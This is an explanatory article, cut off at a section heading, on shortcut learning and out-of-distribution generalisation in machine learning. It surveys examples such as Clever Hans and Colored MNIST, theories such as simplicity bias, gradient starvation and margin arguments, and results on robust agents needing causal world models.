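# Shortcut learning and out-of-distribution generalisation: how a solution strategy determines robustness to altered tasks

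## What a solution strategy is and why a test score does not reveal it

Shortcut learning is a failing in which a system that learns from examples settles on a rule that works on them for an accidental reason. The rule continues to score well while that reason holds. Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability to keep giving right answers when the task differs systematically from the examples. A system's solution strategy is the procedure it uses to get from question to answer, which is distinct from whether the answer is right. This strategy largely determines which changes to the task the system can cope with.

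### Adding 47 and 38

A multiple-choice addition test can show the difference. Each question gives two whole numbers from 0 to 99 and three options, for example 47 + 38 with the options 85, 83 and 91.

A pupil could bring a table of all 10,000 pairs, look up 47 and 38, and read off 85. This is answer lookup, which means giving an answer that was stored beforehand, or fetched during the task, without working it out. Another pupil might add only the last digits, 7 + 8 = 15, and pick the option that ends in 5. A third pupil, who does column addition, writes down the 5, carries the 1, adds 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, and also gets 85. This is principled solving, which means carrying out a procedure that is correct for the whole class of problems, including ones the solver has never met. All three pupils get full marks as long as no wrong option on the test has the right last digit.

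The last-digit rule is a shortcut, meaning a decision rule that does well on ordinary test data but fails where an accidental cue no longer tracks the answer. The cue is accidental here because nothing about addition guarantees that wrong options end in a different digit from the right one; the test-writer just tends to choose them that way. An option is right because it equals the sum, which is the core feature. In this test the right option is also the only one with the right last digit, which is the shortcut feature. If the test-writer drew the wrong options at random instead, about one in ten would share the last digit of the sum, and a pupil who used the rule and guessed in those cases would still score about 90 per cent. A rule like this, right for many inputs but not all, is a heuristic, and researchers have found such rules inside language models.

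Now change the test.

| Alteration | Question and options | Table of pairs | Last-digit rule | Column addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New values | 62 + 19: 81, 84, 77 | Right | Right | Right |
| Rewording | "forty-seven plus thirty-eight": 85, 83, 91 | No entry, if the table lists digits | Right, if the pupil can read the words | Right, if the pupil can read the words |
| Broken cue | 47 + 38: 85, 75, 95 | Right | Has to guess | Right |
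| Extension | 347 + 238: 585, 583, 591 | No entry | Right | Right |
| Rule change | 47 + 38 in base nine: 86, 85, 91 | Wrong (85) | Wrong (85) | Wrong (85), unless the pupil carries at nine |

These rows list the five kinds of alteration that matter for the rest of the subject. Rewording states the same problem in different words. New values change the problem's inputs but keep its form, extension makes the problem longer or larger, and a rule change alters one of its premises. A broken cue is an accidental cue that the tester has removed or reversed.

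The table fails on longer numbers but still works with the answer options that make the shortcut fail. The shortcut still works on longer numbers, so a tester who tried only three-digit numbers would conclude that the last-digit pupil can add. Column addition does best, but two pupils who use it can still give different answers when the rules change, as in base nine. A pupil who learned "carry at ten" as a fixed step will also get 85, which is wrong. A pupil who knows why one carries at ten will see that 7 + 8 is fifteen, which is one nine and six, and will write 6 and carry 1.

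The row for new values makes the lookup table look better than it otherwise would, because this table is complete. A table with half the pairs would answer about half of the new questions. A complete table also grows quickly, needing 10^(2*k*) entries for numbers of up to *k* digits, which is a million for three digits and 10^20 for ten. Column addition also relies on stored answers, the hundred sums of two single digits, but it reuses them in every column.

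The rewording row reveals the least about whether a solver actually adds, because rewording tests the form in which the solver takes in the problem. A lookup table that listed quantities instead of printed digits would still pass, and a solver that adds correctly but reads no English would fail.

### Four levels of decision rule

A machine learning system learns its strategy from examples called training data. To test the system, engineers usually set aside a random portion of the available examples before training. This gives an in-distribution test, whose examples are new to the system but were produced in the same way as the training data. Statisticians call it an i.i.d. test, for "independent and identically distributed". An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses examples that differ systematically from the training data but still have a right answer. White noise would not work as an OOD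 test for a system trained to classify photographs, because it differs from the training data but has no right answer.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with a small experiment. The researchers trained a neural network, a program whose many numerical settings are adjusted during training, to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network sorted new pictures well when they followed this arrangement, but did no better than random guessing when they didn't, because it had learned where the object was and ignored its shape.

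Geirhos and colleagues use the example to sort decision rules into four levels, each a subset of the one before. The first level holds every possible rule, including useless ones such as "answer *star* whenever there is a white pixel". The second holds the rules that fit the training pictures. Some of these overfit, meaning that they are right on the training pictures but wrong on new ones of the same sort; the simplest example is a table that stores only the training examples. The third level holds the rules that also pass the in-distribution test. At least three rules do so with the stars and moons: judging by location, counting white pixels (the moons were smaller) and judging by shape. The fourth level is the intended solution, the rule that the designers wanted the system to learn, which here is judging by shape. It still works on OOD tests where shortcuts fail.

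The taxonomy sorts rules by where they fail, not by how they work. The complete addition table and the last-digit rule are on the same level because both do very well on the ordinary test and fail some other one. But the table uses no accidental cue, and it fails on different problems. That is a good reason to keep "answer lookup" and "shortcut" as separate terms.

### Why more questions of the same sort do not help

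A test score counts only right answers, so if two rules give the same answer to every question that the test-writer's method can produce, they get the same score on every test made by that method, however long. The training data do not separate the rules either. Nothing in the stars-and-moons pictures favours shape over location, so the network could not learn from them which one its makers intended. Researchers call this underspecification, meaning that many different rules fit the training and test data equally well.

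Suppose instead that the rules disagree on a small share ε of the questions. Their average scores can then differ by at most ε, and the probability that a test of *n* random questions includes at least one on which they disagree is 1 − (1 − ε)^*n*. If ε is one in a thousand and *n* is a thousand, this probability is about 63 per cent. The two rules would therefore tie exactly on more than a third of such tests, and on most of the others their scores would differ by only a mark or two, which would look like noise.

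An OOD test avoids this problem by using questions on which the rules disagree. With the options 85, 83 and 91, the last-digit rule and column addition always pick the same answer, but when every option ends in 5, the last-digit rule cannot choose between them. An altered test separates only the rules that give different answers on it, so passing one OOD test rules out only one family of shortcuts. For example, pictures with objects of random size would expose a network that counts white pixels, but not one that relies on location. Moving the objects would expose the location rule, but not the pixel counting.

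Geirhos and colleagues grant that the intended solution, in this case shape, is "in the eye of the beholder", though people often have firm expectations about it. For a pupil who only wants to pass the three-option test, the last-digit rule is quicker than column addition and loses no marks. Designers do not always want a machine to copy the human rule either, since in medicine they may want it to do better than people. The network did generalise, because it applied its location rule to pictures it had never seen, but not in the way its makers wanted.

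### The horse, the rats and the students

Psychologists met this problem long before neural networks existed. Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin that answered sums by tapping a hoof, and a commission that examined him in 1904 found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst altered the test, as he describes in *Clever Hans* (published in German in 1907). He and the horse's owner, Wilhelm von Osten, each whispered a number in the horse's ear, so that neither man knew the answer. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right this way, and 29 of 31 when the men repeated them knowing the answers. With numbers printed on cards, Hans was right 98 per cent of the time when the questioner had seen the card and 8 per cent when nobody had.

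To find the cue, Pfungst fitted the horse with large blinders and noted for each trial whether Hans could see the questioner. Hans answered correctly in 89 per cent of the trials where he could, and in 2 of the 35 where he certainly could not. The questioners unknowingly jerked their heads slightly upward when the taps reached the right number, and Hans stopped tapping when he saw this movement.

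A test that removes a cue is informative only if the cue is really gone. Von Osten at first allowed only small blinders, and in 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether the horse had looked round the edge. Hans answered correctly in 72 per cent of those doubtful trials. Anyone who counted them as trials without sight would have put his score without sight at about half and concluded that he did not need to see. Several observers made this mistake.

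Geirhos and colleagues tell a similar story about rats that seemed to navigate a maze by fine differences of colour, although rats see colour poorly. The rats were smelling the paint, and the ability vanished once the experimenters controlled for smell. The story comes from a colleague's recollection from the early 1990s, later confirmed by email, so it serves better as an illustration than as evidence. The case of Hans is much better documented.

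Students can also approach the same task with different strategies. In *Approaches to Learning*, Marton and Säljö describe a 1970s experiment in which students read a newspaper article about university reform, then answered questions about its content and how they had read it. Those who missed the author's point had tried to memorise the text, while others had looked for its argument. The first approach came to be known as surface learning and the second as deep learning (a term unrelated to neural networks here). Both groups appeared to be doing the same thing. The students who looked for the meaning remembered the text well, but those who tried to memorise it did not.

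Whether surface learning helps depends on the exam. Scouller (1998), in *The influence of assessment method on students' learning approaches*, gave questionnaires to 206 education students who took both a multiple-choice exam and an essay in the same course. They reported more surface learning for the multiple-choice exam. Students who used deep strategies for the multiple-choice exam tended to get lower marks on it, and students who used surface strategies for the essay tended to get lower marks on the essay. The multiple-choice result is a problem for anyone who reads marks as a measure of understanding. However, these are correlations based on students' own reports, and another survey, of 248 Australian students preparing for a hypothetical exam, found no effect of the format on how they studied.

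### Erring in the other direction

Stories like that of Hans motivate Morgan's canon, the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan's maxim that we should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one will account for it. Geirhos and colleagues propose the same rule for machine learning, with shortcut learning as the lower process. The rule would have helped Hans's admirers avoid their mistake. But it is a rule about what to assume before seeing the evidence, and critics of the canon object that there is no agreed ranking of processes from low to high.

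A test score can also mislead. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) rely on the distinction between performance, meaning how well behaviour meets the standard of a task, and competence, the capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats can perform well without competence, while a competent student who panics can perform badly. They argue that researchers who study language models watch for the first problem but tend to overlook the second. In one comparison, people beat language models at matching verbs to subjects in deeply nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions and practice. When another researcher gave the models a few worked examples, they did as well as people or better.

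The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model that has only learned to continue text may be unable to answer in the format a psychological test requires, even when it assigns the higher probability to the right continuation. A drop in score on an altered task is therefore ambiguous. The alteration may have removed a cue the system relied on, or added a difficulty unrelated to the ability being tested, such as English number words for the adder who cannot read English.

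Millière and Rathkopf also warn against treating an unfamiliar strategy as a shallow one. In their example, a system with a giant table of memorised sums is not competent at addition, but a network with a general algorithm is, even if no human adds that way. By that standard, the range of cases a procedure handles matters more than its resemblance to human methods.

### A machine that looks up its conversation

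In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes an extreme case of lookup. He argues against the view that a machine is intelligent if it can answer sensibly whatever anyone types to it, as in Alan Turing's test. Block imagines programmers who list every conversation that two parties could type in an hour and in which one party's replies all make sense. The machine stores this list. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and prints the next line. After the interrogator's second sentence, it searches for the conversations that begin with all three lines so far, and it continues this way until the hour ends.

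Such a machine would reply as sensibly as a person, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". All the intelligence in its replies is that of its programmers. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it is produced. In his other example, the answers are fetched from other people instead of stored. Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once and relays each one's moves to the other. He plays brilliantly, but he would not know what to play if one of them left.

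Philosophers still dispute the conclusion. The article *Behaviorism and psychologism* contends that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows its lack of intelligence. The more practical objection is the machine's size. Block assumes 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and a hundred sentences per hour, which gives 10^1500 possible hour-long conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that his argument requires only that the machine be logically possible. That may well be enough for a claim about the concept of intelligence.

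The size of the table matters for testing real systems. A complete table of hour-long conversations would pass every test that fits into an hour, and only a longer conversation could expose it, just as only larger numbers expose a complete table of two-digit sums. Real memories are far too small to hold such a table, so a system that converses well has to compute some of its answers or it will fail on questions well within the hour. Block suggests that a more feasible imitation would combine a modest stock of stored conversations with tricks like those of Joseph Weizenbaum's early chatbot, which picked out key words and returned stock replies. This hybrid would have no single point at which it began to fail, because its failures would depend on which part was answering.

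## Theory: why training favours shortcuts and what robustness requires

Underspecification explains how a network can learn a shortcut, but not why this happens so often. Theorists have proposed several reasons. The simplest is that the shortcut sometimes does better on the training objective than the intended rule.

### When the shortcut predicts better

In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues built such a task, Colored MNIST, from a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network has to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9). The researchers flipped the labels of a random quarter of the pictures, so the digit's shape gives the right answer only 75 per cent of the time. They then coloured each digit red or green. Colour agreed with the label in 80 per cent of one training set and 90 per cent of another, but in only 10 per cent of the test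 set. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020), which reuses the task, describes the two training sets as equally large, so colour is right 85 per cent of the time in the pooled training data.

Shape and colour go wrong independently of each other, so the pooled training pictures divide as follows.

| Case | Share of training pictures |
|---|---|
| Shape and colour both right | 0.75 × 0.85 = 63.75% |
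| Only colour right | 0.25 × 0.85 = 21.25% |
| Only shape right | 0.75 × 0.15 = 11.25% |
| Both wrong | 0.25 × 0.15 = 3.75% |

The two cues disagree in 32.5 per cent of the pictures, and colour is right in about 65 per cent of those (21.25 out of 32.5). The best possible predictor therefore follows colour when the cues disagree and follows both when they agree, so its answer always matches the colour. It scores 85 per cent on new pictures of the training kind and 10 per cent on the test. A predictor that used only shape would score 75 per cent on both.

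Arjovsky and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way, and it scored 87.4 per cent in training and 17.1 per cent on the test. No rule can be expected to beat 85 per cent on new pictures like those in training, so the network had probably memorised some of the flipped labels. Following colour alone would have given a test score of about 10 per cent, so the network did not go by colour every time. The same kind of network trained on grey pictures scored 73 per cent on the test.

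The training worked as intended, finding the rule with the fewest errors on the training data, which was to classify by colour. More pictures of the same sort would only have confirmed that rule. The only evidence against it is that colour's reliability differed between the two training sets, and pooling the sets hides this difference. The researchers devised the task for invariant risk minimisation, a training method that relies on the difference.

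### The first step of training

Most networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each of the network's numerical settings, called weights, in the direction that reduces a measure of error called the loss. The size of each adjustment depends on the gradient, which measures how steeply the loss changes with that weight.

Take a minimal model of Colored MNIST. Write the label *y*, the colour *c* and the shape *s* as +1 or −1, and let the model's output be *f* = *w*<sub>c</sub>*c* + *w*<sub>s</sub>*s*, with both weights starting at zero. The usual loss for such a model is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−*yf*)). At the start, the gradient on each weight has a size of half the average product of its feature and the label:

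- colour: ½ × (0.85 − 0.15) = 0.35
- shape: ½ × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.25

Colour gains the larger weight at the first step. If it also has three times the amplitude, with values of +3 and −3, its gradient rises to 1.05. Its weight after one step and its values are then both three times as large, so it contributes nine times as much to the output as it would have at its original amplitude. Even a shape feature that was always right would have a gradient of only 0.5, so early training can favour a conspicuous cue over a perfectly predictive one.

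In this small model the head start does not last. Training continues until the weights reach about 1.73 for colour (the logarithm of 0.85/0.15) and 1.10 for shape (the logarithm of 0.75/0.25). Tripling the colour values makes the final weight on colour a third as large and leaves the predictions unchanged. Amplitude would affect the predictions only if training stopped early, or if the head start kept the other feature from being fully learned, as it can in larger models.

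### Simplicity bias

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) studied what happens when an easy feature and a hard one both give the answer. It defined a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible from that feature alone. A feature that is positive for one class and negative for the other needs one piece, while a feature along which the classes alternate in five bands needs four.

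One of their data sets had one simple feature and 49 banded ones, each of which determined the label perfectly. To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled a feature's values among the examples. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks to guessing, while shuffling all the banded features made no difference. The result was the same with 249 banded features. The networks reached 100 per cent accuracy when the researchers removed the simple feature, so they were able to learn the bands.

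The same thing happened with images. Each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph, either a 0 with a car or a 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could reach 95.4 per cent accuracy from the photographs alone.

In Colored MNIST, networks learned the shortcut because it predicted the labels better. Shah and colleagues removed that advantage by adding noise to the simple feature until it could predict only 95 per cent of the labels, while each banded feature still predicted all of them. The networks still relied on the simple feature and scored about 95 per cent, even after a search over the training settings. A bias towards simple rules can therefore reduce accuracy on the ordinary test too.

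They also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer, trained on data with one simple feature, one three-band feature and many pure-noise features. After a fixed number of training steps, the network classifies almost perfectly. By then, its weights on the simple feature are roughly √*d* times as large as those on the banded feature, where *d* is the number of features, and the banded weights have hardly moved from their random starting values.

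It is less clear how far this applies outside constructed data. Shah and colleagues only hypothesise that the accidental cues in real data are simple in their sense. That seems plausible for colour or background, but it is hard to say how many straight pieces a decision boundary would need to detect "grass behind the cow".

### Gradient starvation

The network does not go on to learn the other features partly because of the loss function. Under the logistic loss, each example's gradient is scaled by 1/(1 + e^*m*), where the margin *m* is the amount by which the output favours the right label. This factor is 0.5 when the margin is zero and about 0.007 when the margin is 5. Once a quickly learned feature has given the examples margins of 5, the factor is about 75 times smaller than at the start, which also weakens the gradient for features the network has yet to learn.

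*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name gradient starvation for a case in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave a more general definition. Let *s*₁ be the strength of one feature in the training data, and *z*₂\* the network's response to another feature at the end of training. The first feature starves the second if

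d*z*₂\* / d(*s*₁²) < 0,

that is, if strengthening the first makes the trained network respond less to the second. They proved that this happens whenever the first feature is the stronger and the two are slightly coupled, so that the same examples carry both. The proof covers two classes and two features, in networks so wide that their output is approximately a linear function of their weights.

Their illustration uses two crescents of points, one for each class. When no straight line could separate the crescents, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both the horizontal and the vertical position. When the researchers shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used almost only the horizontal position. Longer training, several standard methods of reducing overfitting and a different optimiser all failed to restore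 the curved boundary.

Pezeshki and colleagues point out that gradient starvation can also help when the dominant feature is as reliable in the test data as in the training data, because ignoring the weaker features protects the network from overfitting to them.

However, gradient starvation does not fully explain shortcut learning. It works as an explanation when the feature learned first handles every training example, but most real shortcuts fail on some of them. In Colored MNIST, colour gives the wrong answer for 15 per cent of the training images. Those images keep small or negative margins and continue to produce large gradients, so one would expect them to teach the network about shape.

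### The margin argument

In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain why such examples may fail to do this. In their task, a "perfect" feature equals the label in every example, so the shortcut adds no information. Each example has 300 numbers: the shortcut multiplied by 10, the perfect feature, and 298 values of random noise. The shortcut agrees with the label in 90 per cent of the training examples and 10 per cent of the test examples.

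A linear model, which adds up weighted features, scored 100 per cent on its 1,000 training examples but less than 40 per cent on the test, even after 50,000 passes through the data. It scored about 90 per cent on test examples where the shortcut was right and about 30 per cent on the others. It had also correctly classified the training examples where the shortcut was wrong, but by memorising their noise.

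Training favours this over the perfect feature because of the solution it approaches. When a linear model can separate the classes perfectly, continued training on the logistic loss moves it towards the maximum-margin solution, which is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares that gives every example a margin of at least 1.

The perfect feature can do this alone with a weight of 1, for a sum of squares of 1. The shortcut is ten times larger, so it needs a weight of only 0.1, for a sum of 0.01. Its margin is then 1 where the shortcut is right and −1 where it is wrong. The model can correct each exception by adding 2 to its margin, using weights that match the exception's own noise. With *k* exceptions and *d* noise values per example, these corrections add about 4*k*/*d* to the sum. For 10 exceptions and 10,000 noise values, that is 0.004. The shortcut with its memorised exceptions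 therefore has a sum of about 0.014, compared with 1 for the perfect feature.

This estimate ignores chance overlaps between the noise of different examples. The overlaps mean that the model needs larger weights, but the disturbance they cause grows only as √*d*, while the correction grows as *d*. Puli and colleagues took the overlaps into account and proved that the maximum-margin solution depends more on the shortcut than on the perfect feature, with high probability, if the exceptions make up less than a tenth of the training data, the noise has enough dimensions and the shortcut is scaled up enough. The model need not be oversized, since this can happen even when it has fewer weights than there are training examples. If a model with fewer weights than training examples gives every example exactly the same margin, it must be using the perfect feature alone.

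The margin argument and simplicity bias are not fully consistent with each other. In the experiments of Shah and colleagues, a rule that used all the features would have had a larger margin, but the networks did not learn it. Puli and colleagues argue that seeking a large margin is what leads models to rely on the shortcut. The accounts differ partly because they concern different models. A linear model approaches the maximum-margin solution, while the theorem about simple features describes a non-linear network after a few training steps. The margin argument also depends on the shortcut's amplitude, yet the networks relied on the simple feature even when it separated the classes by a much narrower gap than the banded one. There are probably at least two mechanisms, and reducing the shortcut's amplitude would weaken only the one based on margin.

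### Failure without a shortcut

The cues discussed so far all correlate with the label in training. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) proved in *Feature Contamination* that a network can also come to depend on background features that are uncorrelated with the label.

The cause is the way hidden units switch on and off. In a common type of network, a unit passes on a signal only if its input is positive, and its weights change only in response to examples that activate it. During training, many units come to respond mainly to one class. Suppose a unit is active for 90 per cent of star pictures and 10 per cent of moon pictures, and a certain background texture has an average strength of 0.5 in both. Stars raise the unit's weight on the texture and moons lower it, but far fewer moons activate the unit. The weight therefore rises by an amount proportional to 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.4. In a linear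 network, every example affects the weight, so the increases and decreases cancel.

The texture does no harm while it stays the same, because it raises the unit's activity on every picture. If the texture reverses in new pictures, it lowers the activity and can switch the unit off, so the network also loses whatever that unit had learned about shape. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in their setting with a one-hidden-layer network, the error on ordinary test data becomes very small while the error on the altered data stays large.

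Zhang and colleagues began with an experiment on much larger networks. CLIP, an image model trained on a very large collection of captioned images, copes well with unfamiliar kinds of picture. The researchers trained new networks to reproduce CLIP's internal representations of the training images. The copies did about as well as CLIP on ordinary tests, but on altered versions of a standard photograph collection they gained only about half of its advantage in robustness over normally trained networks. Zhang and colleagues argue that accidental cues cannot explain the gap, since the copies and CLIP should share them. Their evidence that contamination does explain it is less direct, and consists mainly of maps of the image regions that influenced the answer and measurements of which units respond to which classes.

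This matters for testing because a network may fail on altered pictures even when no feature in the training data gave the answer away. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found another kind of failure in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. Across eight data sets, as inputs became less like the training data, the outputs tended to drift towards the best constant guess, which is the answer one would give without seeing the input. There were exceptions, including inputs designed to fool the network. On Colored MNIST, a constant guess would score about 50 per cent. The actual score of 17.1 per cent is much worse, which suggests that the network was still following a cue that now pointed to the wrong answer.

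### Rewards for the final answer

Language models often learn to solve problems through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a sound derivation and a shortcut that happens to reach the right answer receive the same reward. In *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to derive from this a bound on how well the resulting model can perform.

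They write *R* for the reward, *C* for the reasoning that the problem requires and *S* for the shortcut feature. Their main assumption, called screening, is that in the training data

*R* ⊥ *C* | *S*,

meaning that once we know the shortcut feature, the reasoning feature tells us nothing more about the reward. They also assume that the shortcut is much easier to learn. It follows that a model can earn essentially all the available reward with an internal representation that carries no information about *C* beyond what *S* already gives, and the second assumption is their reason for expecting training to prefer such a model.

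For a model that answers from the shortcut alone, let *η* be the share of the problem space where the shortcut agrees with the correct reasoning, and let *δ* be a lower limit on the average loss elsewhere. The expected loss on altered problems is then at least (1 − *η*)*δ*. If the shortcut works for 80 per cent of the space and the average loss elsewhere is at least 0.5, the overall loss is at least 0.1. The bound does not depend on the number of training examples, so adding more problems of the same kind cannot lower it.

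The result depends mostly on its assumptions. The bound nearly restates what it means to rely on a shortcut, and screening is a strong condition that even Colored MNIST does not meet. In that dataset, the label predicted by colour is correct in 94 per cent of the training pictures where shape predicts the same label and 65 per cent of those where it predicts a different one, so shape remains informative once the colour is known. The result describes an extreme case, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it weakens when the shortcut is hard to learn or the correct reasoning is easy.

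They also changed a rule in 472 mathematics problems, for example by having addition come before multiplication. They compared models supervised on final answers with models supervised on each step.

| Model | Supervision | Usual rules | Changed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Final answer | 68.0% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Each step | 69.9% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Final answer | 79.2% | 43.6% |
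| Qwen2.5-7B | Each step | 81.1% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | Final answer | 46.4% | 22.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | Each step | 47.8% | 36.8% |

The models supervised on answers often restated the new rule correctly and then calculated in the usual order of operations. Chen and colleagues count this order as the shortcut, although it is correct for ordinary arithmetic, just as carrying at ten is correct in base ten. The drop therefore shows that these models cope badly with a rule change, but it does not show whether they solved the original problems by relying on an accidental cue.

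The researchers also note that the drop was larger for the 7B model than for the 3B one, and suggest that larger models may be better at memorising shortcuts. But the two drops were proportionally similar, with each model keeping roughly 55 per cent of its original score. All three models are small by current standards.

### What a robust agent must have learned

These theories explain how systems come to fail. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) instead ask what a system that does not fail must have learned, regardless of how it was trained.

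Their answer involves causal models. A causal model consists of variables, arrows showing which variables directly affect which, and the probabilities of each variable's values given its direct causes. Unlike a table of correlations, it also gives the effect of an intervention, in which someone changes a variable from outside. For example, an arrow from rain to wet streets shows that hosing the street would not bring rain, which the correlation between the two does not show.

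In this setting, an agent observes some variables, makes a decision and receives a utility, a number that measures how well things turned out. Its regret is the best achievable average utility minus its own. The alterations are local interventions, which change a variable by a fixed rule that does not depend on any other variable. For example, a local intervention can set a variable to a constant, add 2 to it, or swap its values if it has only two. A mixture applies several local interventions with given probabilities.

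Let *σ* stand for any such mixture and π<sub>σ</sub> for the agent's policy under it, meaning the rule by which it turns observations into decisions. Suppose that for every *σ* the agent's regret is at most *δ*:

E[*U* | π<sub>σ</sub>] ≥ E[*U* | π\*<sub>σ</sub>] − *δ*,

where *U* is the utility and π\*<sub>σ</sub> the best policy. Then the agent's policies alone are enough to compute an approximate causal model *P*′ of the environment. For each variable *v* and its direct causes pa(*v*),

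|*P*′(*v* | pa(*v*)) − *P*(*v* | pa(*v*))| ≤ γ(*δ*),

where γ(0) = 0 and γ grows linearly with *δ* while the regret is small. With zero regret, the recovered model is exact for all the variables that affect the utility, directly or indirectly. With some regret, the weaker arrows may be missing.

We can infer probabilities from an agent's decisions. For example, suppose an agent must guess whether a patient it cannot see has a fever, and gets 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. We want to find *p*, the probability of fever when someone infects the patient. Suppose we tell the agent that the patient was infected with probability *q*, and otherwise received a drug that rules out fever. The probability of fever is then *qp*, so the best guess changes from "no" to "yes" when *qp* passes one half. If an agent that always makes the best guess switches at *q* = 0.625, then *p* = 1/(2 × 0.625)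 = 0.8. An agent with a regret of up to 0.05 may switch slightly early or late, so the same switching point would only show that *p* is between 0.76 and 0.84. Repeating this for a patient protected from infection shows whether infection affects fever.

The proof applies this idea to whole networks of variables, under several assumptions. The agent's decision must not affect the parts of the environment that determine its utility, which holds for classifying an image but not for driving a car. The best policy must depend on the environment's probabilities, since otherwise one fixed policy would always be best and the agent would have nothing to learn. The theorem also holds only for "almost all" environments. The exceptions are finely balanced ones, such as those where a variable changes how much the utility varies but never its average.

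Richens and Everitt also assume that the agent is told which alteration has occurred. This makes their result stronger, because adapting to an unannounced change is at least as hard and so requires at least the same knowledge. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but cannot experiment on the patients, and has to work out how it affects their diseases and symptoms.

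They also proved the converse, that someone with an accurate causal model can work out the best policy for any alteration of this kind, and that small errors in the model lead to proportionally small regret. Together, the two results show that learning to adapt to all such alterations is equivalent to learning the causal model.

This limits what pooled training data can provide. They leave open which cue to use, and if they contain only the joint frequencies of two variables, they generally also leave open which one causes the other. No training method can then guarantee low regret under all the alterations without further assumptions or data from altered conditions.

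### Agents with many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result in *General agents contain world models* for agents given new goals in the same environment, rather than a changed environment. Here the agent's actions do affect the environment, which has a finite number of states and fixed probabilities of moving between them. The agent can see the current state and get from any state to any other. Its goals are sequences of up to *n* subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another.

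Suppose that for every such goal the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − *δ*) times the best possible. Its policy then determines an estimate of every transition probability *P*, the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ).

For a transition with a probability of one half and an agent with *δ* = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 when *n* is 51 and about 0.05 when *n* is 201. Even an agent that fails often must have a good model in this sense if it can pursue long enough sequences. The proof works by giving the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. The agent's choice indicates which goal it is more likely to achieve.

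The result does not extend to agents that optimise only for the next step. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent's policy can be optimal without revealing anything about the transition probabilities. They also showed that handling new environments takes strictly more knowledge than handling new goals, since an agent can plan well without knowing which of two simultaneous variables affects the other.

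In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, agents that failed completely at some goals still yielded fairly accurate models, as long as they did well on average. The theorem covers only environments that the agent can observe fully.

### How little a few alterations prove

These theorems do not imply that a system has a causal model just because it passed a test on altered tasks. They require low regret under every mixture of local interventions, or for a large family of goals, and a test includes only a handful. The last-digit rule for addition, for example, is a shortcut that still worked on new values and longer numbers.

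Robustness to a single family of alterations can be easy to achieve. In Colored MNIST, a network that ignores colour scores 75 per cent however the digits are recoloured, even though it contains no information about how colour relates to the label.

Stability is also not the same as low regret. In the training set where colour indicates the correct answer 90 per cent of the time, swapping red and green in every picture would reduce that to 10 per cent, as in the test set. An agent that knew about the swap could reverse the old colour rule and score 90 per cent. By Richens and Everitt's standard, the network that ignores colour therefore has a regret of 15 percentage points, and the robust agent is the one that uses colour and understands how the cue changed.

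Even low regret across the whole family would not show how an agent reaches its decisions, because the theorems are about the information its policy contains. A table listing a good decision for every alteration and every observation would satisfy them, and one could extract a causal model from the table, much as Block's conversation machine contains the intelligence of its programmers. Richens and colleagues similarly caution that their result establishes that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses one to plan. They add that poor performance does not show that an agent lacks an accurate model, because it may have learned one and still make errors in planning.

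## Training experiments in which two rules fit the data equally well

To test the theory, experimenters can build training data on which a shortcut and the intended rule always agree. They train a network on these data, then test it on examples where the two rules give different answers. Geirhos and colleagues did this with their stars and moons, where location and shape indicated the same answer in every training picture. Because the experimenters chose both rules, they can tell which one produced a wrong answer.

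A test in which the rules conflict is more informative than one that only removes the cue. Suppose a question has ten possible answers, and the intended rule gives 6 while the shortcut gives 3. A network that was guessing at random because the question was unfamiliar would answer 3 about one time in ten. If it answers 3 nine times in ten, it is almost certainly following the shortcut. Its score would be low either way, so experimenters also count how often the answers match the shortcut.

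Some experimenters control only the test data. They take existing training data, guess which shortcuts it offers, and construct test examples on which those shortcuts fail. This is closer to how models are trained in practice, but it leaves more doubt about which cue the model used. Most of the experiments date from 2018 to 2023 and used models much smaller than today's, so their scores are of historical interest, but the methods are still in use.

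### Cats with elephant skin

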